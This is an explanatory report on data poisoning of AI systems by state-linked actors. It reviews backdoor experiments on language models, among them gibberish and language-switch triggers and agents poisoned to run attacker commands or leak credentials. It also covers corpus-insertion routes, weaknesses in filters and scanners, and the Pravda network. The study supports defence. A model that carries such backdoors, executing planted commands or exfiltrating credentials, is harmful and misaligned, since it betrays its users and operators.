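# Data poisoning, false correlations and metric manipulation: how hybrid actors attack machine learning systems and what monitoring can detect

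## Hybrid actors and the ways into a machine learning system

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of data to make a system that learns from it behave as an attacker wants. It belongs to a wider group of attacks on machine learning systems, which filter email, rank videos, monitor industrial plants for faults and answer questions in ordinary language. These systems learn their behaviour from data, much of which comes from people their owners don't know. Anyone who can supply some of that data has a chance to influence the result, often without breaking into anything, and states and the groups that work for them have reason to try.

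### Who hybrid actors are

A hybrid actor is a state, or a group acting for or alongside one, that combines covert, deniable means to harm an opponent below the threshold of open war. This definition is a narrower version of the one used by the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki, in which 35 states take part. According to its *Hybrid threats*, a hybrid threat is an action by a state or other group intended to weaken or damage a target through a mixture of open and secret methods, some of them military. *Hybrid threats as a concept*, also from Hybrid CoE, names Russia, China and Iran as examples and describes the non-state groups as frequent proxies for authoritarian regimes.

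*Europe's Other Battlefields* (Sikora, Savoia and Schafer, 2026) traces the term "hybrid" to a 2007 report by Frank Hoffman, who meant a mixture of conventional forces, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime. Since 2016 most writers have used it for hostile activity short of declared war, and some military scholars want to drop it because they think it confuses more than it clarifies. Their objection is fair when the subject is strategy, but the term is still useful for machine learning because it identifies attackers who want cheap, deniable methods and can wait.

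Hybrid actors put deniability first. Hybrid CoE explains that they want to escape both accountability and countermeasures, so they design their activities to be hard to detect and to stay under the threshold of war. Russia gets some of its deniability from how it organises the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) describes how Moscow outsources much of its overseas propaganda to a loose set of contractors, media outlets, bloggers and state agencies, many of them rivals. An investigator who identifies a contractor still has to connect it to the Kremlin.

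Poisoning suits hybrid actors well. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* that it can work without the access to a protected system that a conventional cyber operation needs, or the human readers that propaganda needs. It may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up. Finding and undoing the damage takes far more resources than causing it. The planted behaviour can also lie dormant until a crisis, and until then the defender cannot be sure that a model is clean.

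An attacker who leaves false documents on the open web and waits for a developer to collect them has little control over the result, which is partly why the method is cheap. The attacker does not know when the developer will collect the documents, whether a filter will remove them, or whether the finished model will behave as planned. Accounts of the threat tend to omit these drawbacks.

### How a model learns

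The developer of a spam filter gathers many emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs an email through the formula, measures how far the answer is from the label, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with other emails, perhaps millions of times. The parameters tied to the word "lottery" shift because the word keeps appearing in emails labelled "spam", without anyone writing a rule that it is suspicious.

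This procedure does not check whether a regularity holds in the world. If someone arranges for an innocent company's name to appear only in emails labeled "spam", the filter will treat the name as a sign of spam for the same reason that it treats "lottery" as one.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way, except that they learn to predict the next piece of text. The text itself contains the correct answers, so developers don't need to label it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. That is too much for any staff to read, so developers collect it from the web automatically and filter it with other programs.

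After training, operators deploy the model to process new inputs. Its parameters may stay fixed, but many operators keep retraining their systems with fresh data.

### Four places where outsiders supply input

Training data is the most obvious way in. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and the user downloads the contents. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content there. Vassilev and colleagues recommend a simple check in which the publisher also releases a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the original file, and the downloader compares it with the file that arrives. This check detects replaced content, but not a page that was already false when the publisher listed it.

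Retrieved documents are the second way in. In retrieval, a program looks up outside documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A false document can then affect an answer on the day it appears, with no retraining, and the effect ends when the program stops fetching it. The model receives instructions and documents through the same channel, so a document can carry hidden commands as well as false facts. Chatbots have cited the Pravda network, a Russia-linked set of websites, and such citations can come from retrieval, training data or both.

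Live data is what a system observes while it works, such as sensor readings, network traffic and log files. An attack detector in an industrial plant has to be retrained over time because normal readings drift as machinery ages and operators change settings. Researchers have shown that an attacker who can imitate the signals of tampered sensors during retraining can make the detector accept them, so that it misses the real attack.

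The last way into a machine learning system is through feedback. Developers adjust language models using human ratings of the models' answers, and recommendation systems rank posts and videos by views, likes and shares. An outsider can fake these reactions without changing the content. Sikora and colleagues list manipulating platform algorithms among the ordinary techniques of information operations, alongside fake news sites and invented experts.

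These four overlap in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real incidents in which a system kept learning after release, so live input became training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations with Twitter users in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Someone also used a sharing platform to submit many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify the family. Vassilev and colleagues do not name a state behind any of the incidents.

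The main techniques fit on this map as follows.

| Technique | Usual way in | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data, including live data that operators reuse for training | Worse performance overall, an error on chosen inputs, or a backdoor: behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present |
| False correlation | Training data; live data or documents that an analysis system compares | A link between two things that does not hold in the world |
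| Exploitation of algorithmic bias | Any, most often retrieved documents and engagement counts | A preference the system already has now works in the attacker's favour |
| Noise, or chaff | Live data, documents | Worthless input uses up the system's capacity or its analysts' attention |
| Metric manipulation | Feedback, ratings, votes, views | A rank or reputation that genuine users did not give |

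Unlike the other methods, exploiting bias may not require the attacker to change the system at all. A model trained on little text in a small language depends heavily on whatever text exists, and Hanhijärvi gives Irish and Welsh as languages whose small presence online leaves them more open to manipulation. Noise can be a result of poisoning or a separate technique. In one early experiment, researchers trained spam filters on messages labelled as spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filters began to block legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that does this often enough.

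### Two meanings of a false correlation

"False-correlation triggering" is not a standard term. Vassilev and colleagues index attacks under names such as "backdoor poisoning" and "targeted poisoning", but have no entry for false-correlation triggering or metric manipulation. "False-correlation triggering" covers two things that call for different defences.

An attacker can plant a false correlation, called a backdoor, in training data. The classic demonstration, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to use the patch to predict that class, just as it might use whiskers to predict "cat", and then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The correlation held only in the training set. Backdoors may be hard to detect. According to later work, without further assumptions about the attack, they cannot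 be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data.

The other is false evidence, planted so that an analysis system (or an analyst) connects unrelated events. The model may work correctly and still produce a false connection, because somebody arranged the evidence it was given.

Hybrid actors have long planted false evidence to mislead people. Sikora and colleagues describe a Russian operation, uncovered by Austrian authorities in early 2025, in which agents spread stickers and graffiti with far-right symbols and made them look like the work of pro-Ukrainian activists. The operation targeted the public and involved no AI, but a program that linked symbols to movements would have worked from the same false evidence.

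A 2006 experiment falls between the two meanings. Researchers sent fake suspicious traffic to Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for computer worms by finding what samples of suspicious traffic had in common. The fake samples shared elements unrelated to the worm, which led Polygraph to produce wrong signatures. This counts as poisoning because Polygraph was learning from the traffic, but the researchers changed only the traffic it received and never touched a stored dataset.

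A defender who suspects a planted link can search the training data, inspect the model and retrain it. Retraining does not help against planted evidence, so it is more useful to ask where each clue came from and who could have put it there.

### What monitoring measures

The crudest form of monitoring is tracking a model's overall accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is usually enough to reveal attacks that degrade the whole model. It is of little use against a backdoor, because the model performs normally until the trigger appears. Defenders therefore also screen individual data items for poisoning. Screening works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden poisons fewer items and accepts a lower chance of success.

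A screening tool's detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The person reading its alarms wants to know how likely a given alarm is to be right, which also depends on how rare harmful items are. If they are very rare, most alarms can be false even when both rates look excellent, making the tool close to useless to that person.

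Suppose that a collection of one million documents holds 250 poisoned ones, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 225 poisoned documents. It also flags 1% of 999,750 clean ones, which is about 9,998. The share of alarms that are right is

225 / (225 + 9,998) ≈ 2.2%.

In general, if *p* is the share of poisoned items, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. Catching all 250 documents would raise it only to 2.4%. For half of the alarms to be right at the original detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,400.

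How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged items. If a developer deletes them, the collection shrinks by about 1%, which is tolerable unless the losses fall mostly on something scarce, such as text in a small language. Twenty-five poisoned documents would still remain. If an analyst spends five minutes reading each flagged item, the review takes about 850 hours. A 2% chance that a flagged item is poisoned is far too low for a government to accuse another state on the basis of an alarm.

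Running a second detector with the same rates on the documents the first one flagged would raise the share of correct alarms to about two in three, but lower the share of poisoned documents caught to 81%. These figures hold only if the two detectors' errors are independent. They probably are not, since both detectors are likely to flag the same unusual clean documents and may miss the same skilful forgeries.

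### Three grades of evidence

Claims about these attacks rest on three kinds of evidence, which writers often fail to distinguish. The first is documented operations, which investigators, companies or courts can show took place. The second is stated doctrine, meaning what a military or government writes that it intends or ought to do. Chinese military writing on deceiving an opponent's AI is an example, and it is evidence of interest but not necessarily of capability. The third is laboratory results, which show that a technique works under experimental conditions, whether or not anyone has used it in a real attack.

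Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and supports this with four examples of unequal strength. Only one, the Pravda network, involves a hybrid actor. It is a documented operation with links to a state. Tay is also a documented incident, but ordinary users caused it. The case of Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of images with captions, demonstrates a route into training data. The fourth example comes from a research study in which small changes to medical data misdirected a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

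Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious and call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. The two positions are closer than they seem, since placing bad data where a developer may collect it is easy, but making the finished model behave as the attacker intends is much harder.

Evidence that someone carried out an operation does not establish who ordered it, what they intended or whether it worked. Hanhijärvi reports that Russia-linked actors have tried to influence the training data of AI models since early 2025, but acknowledges that the intention is hard to prove in the case of Pravda. Effects are also easy to overestimate. Most of the AI-assisted pro-Russian campaigns she examined failed to reach a significant audience, and leaked documents show that Russian operators count attention in the Western media as a measure of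 success. Heavy coverage of a weak campaign can make its operators look more capable than they are.

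## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents: the training experiments

Until late 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of language models assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) set that share at 0.1%. If attackers need a fixed share, larger training sets are harder to poison, because doubling the training text also doubles the amount of text the attacker must supply. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments.

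In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model of that size with 250 documents. This was a laboratory experiment, and the behaviour they planted was about the simplest possible.

### The 250-document experiment

The group, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

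Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns that gibberish follows the trigger. The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless in itself and they could measure it during training.

They measured it with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

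perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th of *N* tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is then visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The main experiment has no percentage success rate because it measured the rise in perplexity.

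The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. Their share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training.

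### Count or share

To check whether gibberish was a special case, Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, a switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published its intermediate states, and resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned examples mixed in. This time they could report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this.

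The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, the researchers fitted a curve:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

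where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate fixed, the attacker must keep 0.86^*β* × ln *n* fixed, so *β* grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln *n* from 6.9 to 11.5 and *β* by ln(11.5/6.9) / −ln(0.86), or about 3.4. A hundred times more data costs the attacker three or four extra examples. Many other formulas would fit the same points, as the researchers acknowledge, and the flatness of the curve is more trustworthy than its exact form.

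The older work is compatible with this. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share and number of poisoned tokens always rose together and the experiment could not separate their effects. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens (0.001%) but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents), which is within that range.

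Extra clean text does little to dilute the poison, likely in part because a rare trigger never occurs in clean text, so training on more of it doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example.

General damage to a model does shrink as clean text dilutes the poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one with randomly poisoned text, and compared their perplexity on clean passages. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. The simplest theory predicts *a* = 2, because poison shifts the parameters in proportion to *ε*, and near the best setting perplexity rises with the square of a small shift. The measured exponents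 were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the information in language. A defender should therefore expect 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus to have almost no effect on the model's overall quality.

One targeted attack is also a counterexample. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to bias models in favor of a chosen country, religion or politician. At the same 40% share, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This attack had no rare trigger, which fits the explanation above but does not prove it.

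*SilentCall* (2026) is closer to a replication. Its experiments fine-tuned agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, to leak credentials when the system date was in 2026. The attack's success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When these outnumbered the harmless ones, the agents began to misbehave without the trigger, so an attacker who adds too many can lose the secrecy that makes a backdoor useful.

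These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for every model and purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that an experiment with gibberish does not show that an attacker could install a complex data-stealing routine in a frontier model. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%, far below any share that Souly and colleagues tested.

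### Getting the documents into the corpus

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways of doing this. The first, mentioned earlier, is buying listed domains. In many popular collections of images and captions, enough domains had expired months earlier that a buyer could control a modest fraction of the collection. The researchers looked for anybody already exploiting this and found nobody.

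The second depends on timing. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism, but developers often train on periodic snapshots of the site, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if volunteers later remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Zhang and colleagues combined this estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one open training set to argue that an attacker could alter 0.27% of that set.

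That calculation is out of date. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, though a share of documents is not strictly comparable with a share of text. The finding about absolute numbers also makes the share less important, since even a small part of Wikipedia has more than 250 pages. The early work also didn't account for filtering. Developers discard most of what they collect, so a poisoned page must pass their filters to reach the training data.

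Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The planted text survived conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time. Of those pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of the remainder passed the test for English, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% got through all three. Overall:

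0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would therefore have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting, which propagandists already use on human readers. They did not post anything on live sites, so the estimate leaves out spam protection that is not visible in a saved page. Another developer's filters might also be stricter. They ruled out advertisements as a route because Common Crawl's stored pages do not include the advertisements' text.

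So an attacker would have to do more work than the number 250 suggests. The attack would still take little of a state's resources, but 190,000 attempted comments are much easier to notice than 250 documents, and the operators of the comment platforms are best placed to notice them.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

The experiments so far mostly poisoned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. Developers then turn the model into a usable assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations, human preferences and sometimes rewards for completed tasks. Whether post-training removes a backdoor depends on what it teaches the model, which is why the evidence looks contradictory.

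Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text. After two stages of post-training, some models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. An attack that made the model repeat its confidential instructions also survived, as did one that changed its stated beliefs. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusal of harmful requests did not survive, because post-training includes many examples of refusing such requests. Those examples directly counteracted that backdoor but had little effect on the others.

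Souly and colleagues removed most of their language-switching backdoor with a simulated form of safety training. About 100 examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German, which is the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real defender would rarely know which behaviour to train against. Long training on unrelated clean data also weakened the backdoor, though slowly in the pretraining tests. The group did not apply realistic post-training to its gibberish models.

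The most demanding test so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. All the later training data was clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

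Each agent had 32 attempts at every task, and the attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. This measure favours the attacker, although a deployed agent would also meet the same trigger many times. When the trigger was ordinary text that occurs naturally on the target's computers, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model. The backdoor first showed clearly during the initial stage of clean post-training, when the models learned how to act as agents, and the remaining stages barely reduced it.

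These results raise more concern about how well backdoors persist than about how few documents they need. The 0.1% dose was roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of tasks. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test low doses with the more effective trigger. Still, it suggests that a backdoor that must survive post-training and produce a useful action needs far more than 250 documents.

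### Slanted answers instead of gibberish

Slanted answers are more useful than gibberish to a hybrid actor who wants to influence people. An attack that slants answers needs no trigger, since it is meant to affect everyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues shifted their models' preferences between products and got them to favour false statements, for example that California is larger than Texas. The effect persisted through post-training when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, which is a high dose.

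Graf and colleagues tested the same idea on smaller models with lower doses, using short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. After pretraining with 0.1% poisoned text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company on 71.5% of test questions, up from 52.5%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank the gap between the poisoned and the clean model to 2.6 percentage points, which is one or two questions if the test had 60. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, while models with 709 million or more kept less than 15%.

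Their figures also allow a rough check on whether the amount of poison matters or its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poisoned data and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text overall. Before fine-tuning, their preferences had shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The amount of poison seems to matter here too, at least until post-training begins.

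Fading in larger models is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for commands, and nobody has yet explained the difference. The two groups planted different things and used different post-training, and either could be the cause. For now, the claim that a few hundred documents could lastingly change a large chatbot's opinions has much weaker support than the claim about gibberish.

### Screening the data

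The first defence is to check where the data came from. The file fingerprints described earlier catch almost any replaced file, but they also reject files with harmless changes, such as a photograph its owner has resized.

For pages that were already false when someone listed them, a developer can treat text differently depending on who could write it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Dropping every page with a detected comment section would block most poisoning through comments, but it would also remove 3.4% of the crawl, nearly all of it harmless. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added user text as riskier. The same comparison should expose a timed edit to Wikipedia once volunteers have reverted it.

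Developers already remove duplicate documents because repeated text wastes training time, and this would catch an attacker who pasted the same page 250 times. In the test by Graf and colleagues, a duplicate filter did not change how many planted comments survived, presumably because each was on a different page. Souly and colleagues gave every poisoned document its own opening and its own random nonsense, so a filter would have found few exact copies.

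Statistical screening looks for examples that differ from the rest. Draganov and colleagues tested two common kinds: a filter that flags unusual word frequencies and a language model judge that reads each example. They tried both on a well-known backdoor dataset with an obvious trigger word and on their own disguised preferences. In some tests they gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by tuning the word filter to the attack or telling the judge exactly how the attack worked.

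| What the filter examined | Flagged by word frequency | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with an obvious trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless examples in the same dataset | 0% | 6.0% |
| Disguised preferences, attack unknown | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Disguised preferences, attack known | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| A separate clean dataset | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Against the obvious trigger both filters are excellent. Against the disguised preferences they flag poisoned examples about as often as clean ones, or less often, so an alarm carries almost no information. Having another model paraphrase every example did not reliably stop the attack either. (The report returns later to poisoning that leaves each example looking normal.)

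Hershkovitz holds that screening tools struggle when poisoned samples look valid. But a test that checks each document separately works equally well whether there are 250 bad ones or 250,000, so it would be too strong to claim that no known statistical outlier method can find as few as 250. The documents in the gibberish experiment contained hundreds of random tokens, and Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters may catch such text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

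Pessimism about detection is justified when the poison reads like ordinary prose. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three text anomaly detectors and a model judge on poisoned examples that resembled normal questions and answers. Most configurations found none of them, and the best missed more than half. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.378, where a perfect detector scores 1. Quality filters did no better on planted comments. They let through 5.5% of these and 7.2% of genuine comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

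These methods fail more because the poisoned documents resemble clean ones than because they are rare. Rarity does make the alarms less useful, for the base-rate reason given earlier. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, a developer would discard more than nine billion tokens of clean text from a corpus of 260 billion. That loss may be acceptable if the filter works, but it makes no sense for a filter that misses 95% of the poison.

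A more promising approach is to look for what the poisoned examples have in common, since a model could not learn from them if they shared nothing. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this to collections of images and captions, and adjusts how much it removes without needing an estimate of how much is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations and kept substantially more clean data than some competing defences. However, it also removes examples from collections that contain no poison, because clean data has shared patterns too.

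### Testing the finished model

A developer who suspects that poisoned data got through can examine the model. Overall scores are little help in detecting a backdoor, here as elsewhere. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Asking a model about its preferences takes little effort and sometimes works. Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly and used a second model to judge whether anything seemed wrong. The second model flagged a problem in 100% of the tests on a model with an unconditional preference, but also in 30% of those on a clean model. Detection got substantially worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

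Scanners are built to recover the trigger itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on them.

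*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the model. The method scores each token in the vocabulary from the model's parameters alone, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The tests used two small models with backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of every model, but no longer in the overall ranking.

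Developers could learn more about their own exposure by planting harmless backdoors, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A company could add known triggers to a large training run in different quantities, then check which ones survived and whether its scanners find them. That would give direct evidence about models too large for academic groups to afford to train.

Hu and colleagues regard checks on an agent's actions as the more practical defence, because no developer can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it does any damage. The operator can limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky steps. These checks do not stop a chatbot from giving the slanted answers a propagandist would want, because it can give them without issuing a command.

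## A network of websites that reaches chatbots: Pravda

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that automatically copy, translate and republish pro-Russian news and propaganda. Few people read the sites, but chatbots have cited them, and since early 2025 they have been the standard example of a state-linked attempt to feed slanted text to language models. The articles' effect on chatbots is much harder to measure than their number, and the two best-known estimates of it differ more than sixfold.

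### What the network publishes

The first public account of the network was *Portal Kombat* (2024) by VIGINUM, the French government agency that looks for foreign interference online. VIGINUM analysed at least 193 similar sites between September and December 2023. The sites first carried local news from Russian and Ukrainian towns. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they turned to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, the sites only republished material from pro-Russian public figures, Russian news agencies and official Russian statements, and TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, played a central part in creating and running them. This does not establish who gave TigerWeb its orders.

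The network has grown since. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Both work for NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the 150 sites known at the time were in Russian, with names that referred to regions of Ukraine. A few covered a theme such as NATO, and most of the rest targeted particular countries. The network as a whole publishes in dozens of languages. By November 2025 it had about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

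SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month and the NATO site 1,006. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had about 14.4 million. The 67 Telegram channels linked to the network averaged 43 followers.

### Who the articles are for

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested why the network publishes so much despite having so few readers. It argued that the network's articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

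*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), adds technical evidence from two files that website owners write for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. One sets out which pages crawlers may visit, and the other, the sitemap, lists the pages' addresses. On the English-language Pravda site, these files make it easy for crawlers to collect every page. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' answers.

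This evidence fits other explanations too. Any site owner who wants to rank well in a search engine publishes a sitemap, and in 2024 VIGINUM interpreted the network's search optimisation as a way to reach a wide human audience. The sites also existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots cannot have been their original purpose. Copying Russian outlets onto hundreds of new addresses helps to get around European restrictions on them, as Aksyonova points out in an article for the Ukrainian monitoring group Detector Media. Large numbers also look good in reports to funders, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

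Sadeghi and Blachez also cite John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but Dougan has his own websites, so it doesn't show that the people behind Pravda had adopted it. His claims about results are also unreliable. UTS quotes him as saying he had "infected" about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence, a figure with no clear meaning.

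The best direct evidence of intent concerns another organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 of the company's internal documents. The company planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. Its plan for Germany included about 200,000 web pages and hundreds of edits a month. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. So one Kremlin contractor has written down the aim that researchers attribute to Pravda. The inference about Pravda is plausible, and probably right for its expansion since 2024, but no published document confirms it.

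### Training: in the archive, perhaps not in the models

A Pravda article can reach a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. The chatbot's operator can immediately stop retrieval from a site by blocking its address, but this doesn't change what the model has already learned.

To see whether Pravda articles could reach training data, DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive, which held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had come from a single crawl, they would have made up about 0.002% of it. A small share can still do harm, since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. But that backdoor relied on a rare trigger, while Pravda writes about the war, NATO and Western politics, which many other sources in the training data also cover.

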